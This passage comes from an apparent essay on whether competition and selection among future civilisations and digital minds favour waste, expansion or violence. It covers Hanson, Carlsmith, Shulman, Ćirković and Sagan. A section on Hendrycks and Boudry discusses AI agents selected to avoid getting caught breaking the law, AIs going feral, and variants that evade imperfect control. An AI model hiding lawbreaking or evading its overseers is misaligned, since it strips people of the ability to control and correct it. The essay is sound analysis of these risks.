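If *G* is 2 at the frontier, a colony there could launch its seeds a little earlier, accept fewer survivors, and still have more than one. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This can repeat until *G* falls to 1, when launching any earlier would make the line die out. The frontier therefore settles at the highest average speed that colonists can sustain.

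At that speed, a colony that launches a thousand seeds can expect to lose 999 of them. Tougher seeds are therefore much more valuable. Hanson calculates that, if the risk per unit of distance is constant, a trillion plain seeds are worth only as much as a million seeds that are twice as penetrating. The colonists also come to have values suited to the race. Those who fall behind, if they keep their ancestors' preferences, hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations where they are. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

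Colonists do not fight in Hanson's model. A seed that reaches an occupied oasis fails, and he leaves out differences in the resources needed to defend an oasis. He also does not estimate how much of the universe's total resources the colonists would use up, so they could consume nearly everything of value or a tiny fraction of it. The model allows a wave of colonisation to have passed our region long ago and left most of the starlight and matter unused, and he notes that slower colonists with different values might follow the first wave. The paper's title therefore suggests more waste than the mathematics establishes.

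Coordination could prevent the race. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Genes coordinate within a body, and animals within a tribe, but on larger scales living things compete with little coordination, so biologists can predict their behaviour from selection. Colonists' behaviour can be predicted in the same way only if they are similarly uncoordinated.

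### What an agreement could and couldn't cure

Whether rivals can coordinate depends on what they want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes cases on this basis in his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?". He thinks writers on the subject too often confuse two ways in which competition could destroy goodness, by which he means such things as consciousness, pleasure, beauty, concern for the weak and the prevention of suffering.

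Negative-sum competition leaves all parties worse off than an available agreement would. Arms races are an example, because both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere. Carlsmith also counts the race to burn the cosmic commons, at least when the colonists want resources in order to use them.

A standard economic model of contests shows how the waste arises. Two civilisations each own one galaxy and compete for an empty third. Each chooses how much of its own galaxy to burn to win it, and its chance of winning is its share of the total burned. If one burns *c* and the other *d*, the first can expect to gain *c*/(*c* + *d*) − *c*, counting a whole galaxy as 1. When each responds as well as it can to the other, both burn a quarter of a galaxy. Together they destroy half a galaxy, and each has an even chance of winning. Their chances would be the same if they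 agreed to burn equal, tiny amounts, so both have a reason to agree. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many such losses, since better technology may help rivals make commitments that others can trust.

Agreement won't help if the rival wants what the agreement would prevent. Carlsmith approaches this problem through what the researcher Paul Christiano calls the "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy and so have no built-in disadvantage. For example, a utilitarian might compete with an agent that wants only to make paperclips. Both need resources first, so the utilitarian can do everything the paperclip-maker does until it has secured them, and then use them to create happiness instead.

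Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent with locust-like values, which aims only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a galaxy, it might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next. The utilitarian and the paperclip-maker would both hate to do this, because each wants the galaxy for something. They could agree with each other not to burn it, but they can't make that agreement with the locust, because it gives up nothing it wants by burning the galaxy.

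In the contest model, a locust would burn its entire galaxy. A civilisation that values the new galaxy only for itself can then expect to gain *c*/(1 + *c*) − *c*, which is negative for every positive *c*, so its best choice is to burn nothing and let the locust win.

Carlsmith gives other reasons why strategy-stealing might fail. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, or may have frail biological humans to protect. The most competitive strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which good agents want to avoid but their rivals don't mind. Agents that don't stop to reflect may gain an advantage even if they make mistakes by their own standards. It may be easier to persuade people of some values than of others.

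Carlsmith admits that his locust argument is a little "cheat-sy", because he picks the rival from among all possible value systems, and competition may never produce that one. He still sees a reason to expect something like it. Agents who begin to value power and growth for their own sake may gain an advantage, which creates a gradual pressure towards locust-like values. Similarly, Hanson's colonists might at first regret the waste and be willing to sign an agreement to stop it, but after many generations of selection the frontier would belong to people who don't regret it. An agreement might therefore be possible only early on.

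A world of locusts might still have some value. Many of its inhabitants would probably be intelligent, because they would have to build spaceships and solve new problems. If every sufficiently intelligent mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, they would be conscious, and Bostrom's mindless outsourcers could not exist. Carlsmith treats this as an open question and still thinks unconstrained competition could be extremely bad.

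### Shulman's reply

In 2012, the researcher Carl Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, and the "Locusts" want only to expand. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would lose very little to the Locusts, because they would first expand at nearly the highest possible speed to the most distant galaxies they could reach, and only then use their resources to create good lives.

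This reply separates competing from doing enjoyable activities. Bostrom's hobbyists do both at once, so they fall behind. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a parent who hires a security guard. The guard does the work, the parent's values direct it, and the children benefit. Similarly, Shulman's probes can be as single-minded as any locust's while they work for people who will live later.

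The Eudaimonians' probes must carry instructions about what to do when the expansion ends. Shulman expects any such probe to need a vast store of information for navigation and building, so the extra instructions might add only a billionth to its data, and data might be a small part of its mass. He estimates that the instructions might slow travel by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or about four days' travel at the speed of light. This is much less than the random variation from collisions and the uneven spacing of stars.

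This handicap is too small to matter, because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within a few billion light-years can be reached. If there were no limit to how far the two civilisations could spread, the handicap would eventually be fatal. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them.

Shulman adds that burning resources makes the most sense early on, when each new colony can lead to many more. Eudaimonians would burn resources then too, but they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies, which lead nowhere else. The contest model gives the same pattern. If the empty galaxy opens the way to three more like it, winning it is worth 4, and the Eudaimonians' expected gain against a locust becomes 4*c*/(1 + *c*) − *c*. This is greatest at *c* = 1, so they burn their whole galaxy and match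 the locust. Near the end of the race, they would stop matching it and keep what they had. Shulman suggests that if the two civilisations split the accessible universe evenly without waste, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

### When the reply fails

An even split without waste is possible only if burning resources gives little advantage. Physics offers some support for this. A ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light can go only about 1% faster, however much energy it uses, and even reaching 99.9% takes about three and a half times as much kinetic energy. But colonists can also burn resources to build more ships or shorten their stops, and both would help in Hanson's model. If such methods work well, Eudaimonians can keep up only by burning most of the resources they hoped to use, and they might win half of the universe with little left in it.

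The Eudaimonians also need to start on time. In Shulman's example of civilisations ten light-years apart, suppose both travel at almost exactly the speed of light and chance plays no part. No star is more than ten light-years closer to one civilisation than to the other, so if the Eudaimonians spend eleven years deciding what a good life is before launching, the Locusts will reach every unclaimed star first. That delay matters far more than carrying the instructions, which slows the Eudaimonians by only four days in ten billion years. They could avoid it by launching at once and sending further instructions after the probes, as Shulman suggests, provided that the probes still obey when the message arrives.

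The plan also depends on the Eudaimonians' values lasting. Their probes have to put off pursuing the project's purpose for billions of years without coming to value expansion for its own sake. Shulman thinks this is much easier for machines than for animals, because error-correcting codes can prevent nearly all copying errors.

The Eudaimonians must then defend what they have claimed. If a locust can seize settled galaxies, the Eudaimonians have to keep putting resources into weapons even after every galaxy is settled, and the time for good lives may never come. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that defenders will have the advantage in space, and so puts the expected loss to unrestrained locusts at about 20% of the future's value. These figures are guesses, and Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about war in space.

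Shulman's reply works less well against Bostrom's scenarios within a single economy. It depends on the race across a limited universe coming to an end, so that the Eudaimonians can postpone enjoyment until then. Competition between uploads for the same work may never end, so those who postpone enjoyment to keep up might postpone it for ever. Secure property would help them, because an owner with enough to live on can stop competing and accept a shrinking share.

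### Where violence enters

Bostrom and Hanson give reasons to worry about competition that don't depend on step 3 of the argument from nature, the claim that competition produces violence. Selection can favour mindless work or haste even without war.

Selection would also favour violence if conquest were the best way to spread. *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes the present world as the result of billions of years of fierce competition to control the future. Empires have spread by conquering their neighbours, but religions and ideologies have spread by teaching the young and converting outsiders, and some groups have grown by having many children. Successful strategies can even include altruism, usually to gain prestige or make deals that benefit both sides. A writer who predicts violence from fierce competition must therefore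 explain why conquest would do better than these methods.

Carlsmith compares a locust world to nature today, which some people think is bad and others think is mixed. He expects war in such a world, and he may well be right. But the danger he describes comes mainly from his assumption that locusts consume faster than anyone else, and his worry about their weapons applies only if attackers have the advantage in space.

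Fear of locusts could cause violence even if the locusts never attacked. Since no agreement would restrain them, Carlsmith's remedy is to stop anyone from creating them, or to keep them from growing strong. This might mean limits on reproduction, colonisation and military power, a prospect he finds frightening. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A civilisation that expected to lose to locusts would have a reason to attack them while they were weak. This is Hobbes's anticipation again, but here the fear is of being slowly displaced.

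## The view that advanced civilisations leave natural selection behind

Hanson's colonists and Carlsmith's locusts have the goals they do because selection favours agents with those goals. If selection stopped acting on advanced civilisations, we would have much less reason to expect either. Step 4 of the argument from nature, the claim that civilisations remain subject to the same process as animals, would also fail. The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks selection will stop shaping a civilisation once it is postbiological, meaning that its members no longer come from biological reproduction.

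### Ćirković's argument

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković accuses Torres of inconsistency for giving posthumans the motives that Hobbes attributed to ordinary human beings. Ćirković traces aggression, defence of territory and favouritism towards kin to natural selection, and expects beings no longer shaped by selection to lose these traits.

His example is the society of uploaded minds in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997). They live in virtual cities and can easily copy themselves, send some copies to other galaxies, and later merge with any that are willing. They have no genetic lottery, in which each child receives a random half of each parent's genes. They also have no kin selection, the process by which a gene spreads because it makes its carriers help relatives who probably carry it too. They face little scarcity, because they need only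 some energy and the galaxy is large.

Ćirković applies the same reasoning to expansion. His 2008 paper "Against the Empire", quoted on the interstellar exploration website Centauri Dreams, argues that filling every available niche is a consequence of natural selection, not a property of life or intelligence as such. He expects advanced civilisations to resemble city-states more than empires. They would stay near home, use their resources efficiently and watch the rest of the galaxy through telescopes and probes. Even the death of their star need not force them to move. Fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and he calculates that the gravity of the remnant could supply at least ten times as much.

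Part of this case rests on a definition, since Ćirković calls the suppression of biological imperatives the "very essence" of postbiological evolution. But a civilisation can give up biological reproduction and keep its biological drives. The first uploads would be working models of human brains, with human tempers, and someone would have to decide to change those tempers. Ćirković gives good reasons to think such beings could lose their aggression, but his reasons for expecting this to happen are weaker.

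Ćirković concedes that goals and ideologies could still divide postbiological civilisations. He answers that conflict need not involve aggression, and that Torres has to show that war is caused mainly by things other than evolved drives. That demand is fair, since Torres predicts war, but Ćirković also needs evidence for his own prediction that postbiological civilisations will be much more peaceful and stable than biological ones.

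### The three conditions for selection

*The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2024) discusses the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance, and unequal rates of survival or reproduction. None requires genes, so all three could still hold if genetic inheritance ended.

Variation would remain, since the genetic lottery is only one source of it. Ćirković himself expects postbiological people to become more diverse than any people so far, and he defends that diversity against Torres. Inheritance would become more exact, because a copied mind passes on everything, while a human parent passes on only half of their genes. Abundance would not make everyone reproduce at the same rate. If one upload makes ten copies of itself each century and its neighbour makes none, the first kind becomes more common even though nobody lacks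 resources, which is also how Darwin's Arctic plants spread.

Kin selection may also persist in advanced civilisations. Two copies of one upload are more closely related than any brother and sister, so a tendency to help one's own copies at the expense of strangers could spread among uploads for the same reason that favouring kin spread among animals.

Ćirković suggests that another mechanism might replace selection, and names Lamarckian inheritance and genetic drift. In Lamarckian inheritance, parents pass on traits they acquired during life. This changes where variation comes from, but selection can still act on the acquired traits if they affect how fast those who have them spread. Drift, which is change by chance, is a better candidate because it can overwhelm selection when a population is small.

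Elsewhere in the same paper, Ćirković relies on selection himself. To show that the future won't contain every conceivable kind of posthuman in equal numbers, he compares a "paperclip maximizer" with a "spaceship maximizer". He says that the second would win any realistic conflict between them, violent or not, and would then leave more progeny and fill the universe with its values. This is selection between lineages, and it favours expansion. Ćirković could reconcile the two passages by saying that selection ends inside a civilisation and continues between civilisations, but then the spaceship-builders should also come to outnumber his city-states. A reader of Centauri Dreams made the same objection, that if even one civilisation expands, it will take over the galaxy. Another reader gave a prudent reason for any culture to spread that doesn't depend on biology, which is that no single disaster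 can then destroy all of it.

### Keeping values fixed

A civilisation might instead escape selection on purpose, by preventing the variation that selection needs. Assadi explains how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might make this possible. He defines AGI as AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or effectively than people can. Writing is currently the best way to convey information to the future, he says, but books can be destroyed, and writing something down always loses part of it. Values also change because people die and their successors often disagree with them.

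AGI systems could avoid both problems. They could store a detailed record of a civilisation's values and protect it with error correction, which uses redundant data to find and repair mistakes. The simplest method is to keep three copies and accept the majority value for each digit. If each copy of a digit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about three times in a trillion. The systems need not age or die, and they could respond intelligently to threats to their hardware. If their goals drifted anyway, someone could restore an earlier version. Assadi adds that human leaders who had stopped ageing could stay in power indefinitely, which would remove the changes in values that come with each new generation.

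Restoring an earlier version requires someone who still holds the old values and has the power to act on them. If most of a civilisation's members have drifted, they may see nothing to repair. Bostrom proposes "safety pacts", in which an agent, before changing itself, authorises trusted others to undo the change if its earlier self would have disapproved. An upload could appoint a copy of itself to supervise.

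Bostrom agrees that advanced technology could nearly eliminate random mutation. Engineers could encrypt a self-copying machine's instructions so that almost any accidental change would destroy the machine instead of altering its behaviour. They could check a copy of an uploaded mind against the original several times before running it. Even biological parents could screen embryos for mutations or use cloning to avoid mixing their genes.

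But Bostrom thinks new variants would appear anyway. Two mental modules that are harmless separately might behave unexpectedly when connected. A new mental capacity might interact with old ones in ways its designers didn't foresee. A mind might grow into a ruthless competitor although nothing in it suggested this at the start, or a new idea might turn it into one. Preventing all of this might require banning experiments, self-improvement and social reform, and he considers the resulting "fossilized world" undesirable in itself.

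A ban on new variants would also come too late if the founding population already included a few people eager to copy themselves. Bostrom thinks it is safe to assume that it would include such people, and he sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical.

### How fast a small advantage grows

A few expansionists might seem harmless in a large and contented civilisation. Suppose that they hold 0.1% of its resources and that their holdings grow 1% faster per period than everyone else's. If *p*₀ is their share at the start and *p*ₙ their share after *n* periods, then

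*p*ₙ/(1 − *p*ₙ) = 1.01ⁿ × *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀).

They begin with one unit for every 999 that the others hold, so they reach half of the total when 1.01ⁿ = 999, which takes *n* = ln 999/ln 1.01, or about 694 periods. After 347 periods they still hold only about 3%, so a civilisation that judged the danger by their current share would notice it late. They hold 99.9% another 694 periods after reaching half.

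Even if the expansionists are very rare at first, that does little to protect the others. If they began with a share of one part in ten billion, they would need about 2,314 periods to reach half, a little over three times as long as from a share of 0.1%. The size of their advantage matters much more. With an advantage of 0.1% per period and a starting share of 0.1%, they would need about 6,910 periods. If a period is a century, that is 691,000 years, which is still short compared with the billions of years that the writers on space colonisation have in mind.

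Nobody in this calculation has to fight. The expansionists might simply save more and enjoy themselves less, like the workers in Bostrom's peaceful scenarios.

The calculation assumes that the advantage lasts, that the expansionists' successors keep it, and that nobody imitates them. Assadi suggests that the first assumption may not hold today, because technology changes so quickly that a practice may stop being advantageous before it can spread. This may help explain why practices that seem to put their adopters at a competitive disadvantage are still widespread. His example, which he admits is controversial, is that many countries restrict nuclear energy more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. If technology eventually stops changing, one set of practices could stay advantageous long enough to take over. A civilisation that had already invented nearly everything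 would then be more exposed to selection than ours is, which is the opposite of what Ćirković expects.

### What would stop the growth

The expansionists' share of resources can keep rising only while they can acquire them faster than others do. At first they can do this by claiming empty territory. Suppose that after 300 periods no empty territory is left, every owner's property is secure, and nobody sells. The expansionists then hold about 1.9% and stay there. They may still make more copies of themselves, but the copies have to divide the same resources. If some territory were still unclaimed, or if the strong could rob the weak, the expansionists' share could keep rising.

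Policing could work even with an open frontier. A government would only have to cancel the 1% advantage, for instance with the kind of tax Bostrom proposes, and could leave the expansionists otherwise free. But it would have to keep cancelling the advantage, because at 1% per period, the ratio of the expansionists' holdings to everyone else's would double in about 70 periods without the policy. Assadi warns that a world government might last for a million years before breaking into competing states, and still have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life.

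Selection also weakens when it has few independent units to act on. In a standard model from population genetics, a fixed number of units, *N*, replace one another partly by chance. One of them has a reproductive advantage *s*, and the probability that its descendants eventually replace all the others is roughly

(1 − e^(−2*s*))/(1 − e^(−2*Ns*)).

With ten units, one with a 1% advantage has about a 10.9% chance of its type eventually replacing the others, compared with 10% for a unit with no advantage, so the outcome is almost entirely luck. With ten thousand units, the favoured unit's chance is about 2%, roughly 200 times what it would be by luck alone. Selection might therefore do little to determine how a galaxy with ten independent powers develops. A singleton has only one power, so there can be no selection between powers.

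These are more reliable ways to escape natural selection than changing from biological to digital life. They also apply to a civilisation of ordinary humans, and uploads could lack all of them.

### Selection within and between civilisations

Bostrom's warning that selection would continue among rival powers also applies to whole civilisations. Civilisations differ from one another, their colonies resemble them, and some establish more colonies than others. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection may therefore hold between civilisations even when selection has ended within each one.

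Fixed values make selection between civilisations more effective. If a civilisation's values drift at random, its distant colonies may not share whatever made it expand, whereas error correction could keep their values exactly the same for a million years. So the methods Assadi describes could stop evolution inside a civilisation while making the civilisation itself a better replicator.

Suppose a galaxy has a hundred civilisations, each uniform and unchanging. Ninety-nine are Ćirković's city-states. The other founds a daughter civilisation with identical values every 10,000 years, and each daughter does the same. No selection takes place inside any of them, yet after 70,000 years there are 128 expanding civilisations and 99 city-states. The city-states may have lost nothing they cared about, but most of the galaxy's civilisations are now the expanding type.

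This selection might be weak or short-lived. Boudry and Friederich borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between paradigmatic and marginal cases of Darwinian evolution. Empires and human societies are marginal because they grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. A civilisation that founds distinct colonies comes closer to the paradigm, but there may be few such civilisations and they may reproduce slowly. If they meet only after each has filled the space around it, their growth rates will already have determined the size of their regions. After that, selection between them could continue only if some collapsed or one could take territory from another. Whether selection ever ends therefore depends partly on whether conquest benefits the conqueror, so anyone who predicts conquest from continuing selection may be assuming the conclusion.

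### Hendrycks on digital successors

Ćirković's postbiological beings shed the drives of their biological ancestors, but the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks worries that digital beings could acquire such drives even if they start without them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that evolutionary forces could give the most influential future AI agents selfish tendencies. He reasons that natural selection produces selfish behaviour except in limited circumstances, which he thinks AI development doesn't provide. He adds that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures people would otherwise apply.

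Hendrycks thinks AI agents will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection because they will differ from one another, developers will base new ones on old ones, and some designs will spread more widely than others. He imagines companies that replace the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Their agents have more options, so these companies may do better, and rivals may copy them.

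Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. An AI that takes over someone's job can be selfish in this sense, so the argument is first about people losing control and only indirectly about violence. He also allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition and stop the selection that depends on it.

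Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion, because dog breeding also meets them. Breeders have produced many kinds of meek and obedient dogs, partly by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from reproducing. The traits selection favours depend on who controls reproduction. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI will undergo selection in the minimal sense, but his conclusion holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the traits. They accept that AIs which "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time, would be a grave danger. They add that very intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution, in which case selection still wouldn't be blind.

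The debate continued in 2026. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an essay by Boudry, discusses a paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. This is nearly the same distinction, but they find it less reassuring. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, another version of the essay, quotes their objections and answers them:

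- Farmers select animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't affect whether people can control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people's superiority in that ability is what gives them control. Boudry answers that chess programs far surpass human players and are no harder to control. This comparison is weak, since a chess program can't do anything except play chess.
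- Many different users can copy and modify openly available AI systems, so the process looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders are still breeders, and that medieval crops and dogs came about in this way.
- Any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI favours the variants that evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no permanent winner.

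Selection by intelligent breeders need not produce aggression, as Boudry and Friederich argue, but it can if the breeders are competing with each other. As they acknowledge, an army could breed AI systems for lethality, as people have bred fighting dogs, and those systems would be fully domesticated in their sense of the word. A state that fears its neighbours will copy the minds that help it win. So in a civilisation of designed minds, control over reproduction prevents violent traits from spreading only if whoever has that control doesn't want those traits.

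### The self-destruction filter

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman proposed in 1983 that selection might favour peace, because aggressive civilisations destroy themselves before they can spread between the stars, so those that do spread are mostly peaceful. According to an essay in Cato Unbound, Sagan held that humanity must grow up or annihilate itself through nuclear winter, and that other species at the same stage would wipe themselves out if they didn't cure themselves of aggression. This process is a kind of selection, because civilisations persist at different rates according to their temperament. Sagan and Ćirković therefore both expect advanced civilisations to be peaceful, but for nearly opposite reasons.

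The filter's mechanism is plausible, because a civilisation confined to one planet can destroy itself with weapons it invents long before it can travel to other stars. But it selects against fighting *within* a civilisation, so a state that conquered its whole planet and then kept order by force could pass through the filter and remain hostile to everyone else. The filter also selects less specifically for peacefulness as the list of dangers grows. The *Cato Unbound* essay suggests updating nuclear winter with nanotechnology plagues, runaway synthetic biology or rebellious AI. Carelessness could cause any of these, so an aggressive but careful civilisation might survive where an entirely peaceful but careless one would not.

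An imperfect filter may also achieve little if the aggressive civilisations that survive it expand much more than the peaceful ones. Suppose that half of a thousand civilisations are aggressive, that 99% of these destroy themselves, and that accidents destroy 20% of the peaceful ones. Five aggressive and 400 peaceful civilisations remain, so almost 99% of the survivors are peaceful. But if each aggressive survivor then settles a thousand star systems and each peaceful one stays in its own, aggressive civilisations hold about 93% of the inhabited systems. If the peaceful ones settle a hundred systems each, the aggressive share falls to about 11%.

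David Brin, in *Xenology: The Science of Asking Who's Out There*, reports that Newman and Sagan also expected truly advanced cultures to practise zero population growth. But peaceful civilisations that stopped growing would leave most of the galaxy to any aggressive ones that got through the filter. The filter could still protect the galaxy if the aggressors' colonies destroyed themselves as readily as planets do. A line of colonies dies out if each one founds, on average, fewer than one lasting colony before it perishes, so aggressive settlers who expanded quickly enough would still survive.

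There is almost no evidence about how strong the filter is. NASA's *Do Intelligent Civilizations Across the Galaxies Self-Destruct?* (2017) calls humanity the test case, but the outcome isn't known yet. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence because only survivors can ask the question, as Bostrom pointed out about life's past progress. The lack of detected signals is consistent with a filter that destroys nearly everyone, but also with a galaxy in which intelligent life is very rare, or one full of quiet city-states. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) observes that many discussions of contact assume a scenario drawn from the author's own hopes and fears. Sagan hoped to persuade people to disarm, and the *Cato Unbound* essay calls his political and moral motives clear. The filter may still be real, but so far the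 case for it describes a mechanism without measuring how often it works.

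## The view that selection builds cooperation

Sagan's filter removes aggressive civilisations, so peaceful ones remain. Selection could also favour peace more directly, if those who help one another leave more descendants than those who fight. The argument from nature would then fail at its third step, because competition would reward cooperation at least as often as violence. Biologists were already arguing about this in the nineteenth century.

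### Huxley and Kropotkin

One of the best-known images of nature as violent comes from T. H. Huxley's *The Struggle for Existence in Human Society* (1888), which compares the animal world to a gladiators' show in which the strongest, swiftest and most cunning live to fight another day. Huxley thought early humans had lived in much the same way. He described life outside the family as "a continual free fight", which he identified with Hobbes's war of each against all.

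Huxley did not recommend any of this. He considered nature neither moral nor immoral, since the wolf's body is as well made for catching deer as the deer's is for escaping. He thought society began when people replaced war with peace, and that its purpose is to limit the struggle. He also rejected pessimism, because people enjoy many things they don't need for survival, such as music and natural beauty.

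Huxley's main worry was population. He imagined an Atlantis of perfectly virtuous people who produce exactly as much food as they need. If ten more are born, somebody must go short of food, however good everyone is. Like Bostrom's uploads, these people can ruin each other without fighting. Britain in 1888 had 36 million people, gained more than 300,000 a year and grew food for less than half of them, so it had to outsell neighbours who were presumably just as peaceful. Huxley thought this struggle would become as sharp as any in wartime.

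The Russian anarchist and geographer Peter Kropotkin replied in a series of articles that became the book *Mutual Aid*. Its introduction, which appears in The Montreal Review's *Mutual Aid A Factor of Evolution*, describes his travels in Siberia and Manchuria as a young man. He looked eagerly for competition between animals of the same species and found hardly any. Weather caused most of the deaths. Snow in early October could make an area as large as France and Germany impassable, and ruminants died there by the thousand. Where animals were plentiful, he saw them cooperating. Tens of thousands of fallow deer, fleeing the coming snow, gathered from an immense territory to cross the Amur River at its narrowest point.

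Kropotkin and Huxley each conceded a good deal to the other. In *Mutual Aid* (1902), Kropotkin accepted that there is "an immense amount of warfare and extermination" between species. He claimed that there is as much mutual support, or perhaps more, within a species, or at least within a society, but admitted that nobody could easily estimate the proportions. He also said he had deliberately neglected the anti-social side of animals and people because other writers had described it so often. According to the political theorist Ruth Kinna, in *Kropotkin and Huxley*, Kropotkin at first misrepresented Huxley's position but eventually acknowledged his wider concern with ethics.

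Huxley, in the "Prolegomena" (1894) to *Evolution and Ethics*, accepted that the societies of bees and ants arose because cooperation helped them in the struggle for existence. He saw no reason to doubt that human society began in a similar way. In an 1893 lecture, he had said that moral progress depends on combating the "cosmic process", his name for the natural course of evolution. But he added in a note that morality is, strictly speaking, part of that process, just as the governor that limits a steam engine's speed is part of the engine. Kropotkin, in *Justice and Morality*, thought Huxley's notes contradicted one of the lecture's main ideas. The philosopher John Dewey, in an 1898 essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*, took the remark about the governor as a sign that Huxley had never given up his evolutionary convictions.

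Huxley and Kropotkin still disagreed about population. Kinna argues that Kropotkin's main target was Malthus. If natural checks such as storms keep animals below the number their food can support, the animals have little reason to fight over food. In 1910 Kropotkin admitted that his original answer to Malthus was inadequate. Siberia was also a favourable place to look for one, since Darwin had already said that in the harshest climates the struggle is almost exclusively with the elements. An advanced civilisation may have removed most natural checks on its numbers. Unless it limits births, it will be closer to Huxley's Atlantis than to Kropotkin's Siberia.

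### Kin selection and reciprocity

Kropotkin collected cases of animals helping each other but left the origin of the instinct to later research. The instinct is puzzling because helping others lowers an animal's own chances of surviving and reproducing. If animals help everyone around them equally, those that accept help and give none will leave more offspring, and helping will die out even if the species would do better with it. Kropotkin's observation that sociable species flourish therefore can't explain how sociability survives within a species.

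One solution is kin selection, and in 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when it favours helping a relative. Let *c* be the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and *r* their relatedness, which is roughly the chance that the relative inherited the same gene from a shared ancestor. Helping is favoured when

*rb* > *c*.

This is Hamilton's rule. Full sisters in most animals have a relatedness of ½. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of her own and her help lets a full sister raise three more. Then *rb* is 1.5, which is greater than the 1 chick she gave up, so the tendency to help spreads. If she gives the same help to a half-sister, whose relatedness is ¼, *rb* is only 0.75 and the tendency declines.

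Between exact copies of one uploaded mind, *r* is 1, so selection would favour any help that gave the recipient more than the helper lost. Hamilton's rule gives no reason to help a stranger, because *r* is zero. Civilisations that arose independently would be strangers in this sense.

Strangers can still cooperate if they expect to meet again. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that selection can favour helping an unrelated animal that is likely to return the favour. Robert Axelrod and Hamilton analysed this in 1981 with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better in any single round by refusing to cooperate, although both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. One successful strategy, "tit for tat", cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

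A simple version of the game shows when this works. In each round, a player can pay *c* to give the other *b*, and after each round there is a chance *w* of another. Two tit-for-tat players each gain *b* − *c* per round, which adds up on average to (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). A player who always refuses gains *b* from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperation does better when

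(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which is the same as *wb* > *c*.

If helping loses the helper 1 point and gains the recipient 3, the chance of another round must be more than one in three for cooperation to last. Civilisations that live beside the same neighbours for millions of years might easily meet this condition. But if one could destroy a neighbour in a single attack, it could prevent the next round and escape punishment for what it did in this one.

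Reciprocity also doesn't benefit those who can't return a favour. Brian Tomasik, who wrote the essay on Darwinism at Reducing Suffering, expects reciprocal altruism among powerful agents to persist and even intensify, because it helps them succeed. He is much less sure that compassion for powerless beings will last. Powerful civilisations could therefore live in peace with one another and still mistreat the minds they control.

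### How separate organisms became parts of larger ones

Kin selection and reciprocity explain why separate organisms help each other. Sometimes cooperation has gone further, and the cooperators have stopped being separate. In many of the transitions that John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry discuss in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), things that could once reproduce independently became able to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole.

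Genes that once copied themselves separately became linked in chromosomes. Bacteria that lived inside other cells became mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells. Single cells formed multicellular bodies, in which a liver cell works for the body but leaves no descendants beyond it. Insects formed colonies in which most workers raise the queen's offspring and have none of their own.

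In each case, selection among the parts could have destroyed the whole, because a part that reproduced more and cooperated less might have outgrown the others. Different mechanisms prevent this. A cell normally copies all the genes on a chromosome together, so no gene can easily multiply faster than its neighbours. Most animal bodies grow from a single fertilised egg, so their cells are almost genetically identical and Hamilton's rule strongly favours cooperation between them. Honeybee workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay. These controls can fail, as in cancer, where one line of cells multiplies and harms the body.

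Shared ancestry makes such unions easier but doesn't guarantee them. The slime mould *Dictyostelium*, one of Tomasik's examples, lives as single cells that band together to reproduce when food is short. Some cells die to form a stalk that lifts the others, which survive as spores. When unrelated strains mix, one may contribute less than its share to the stalk and more to the spores.

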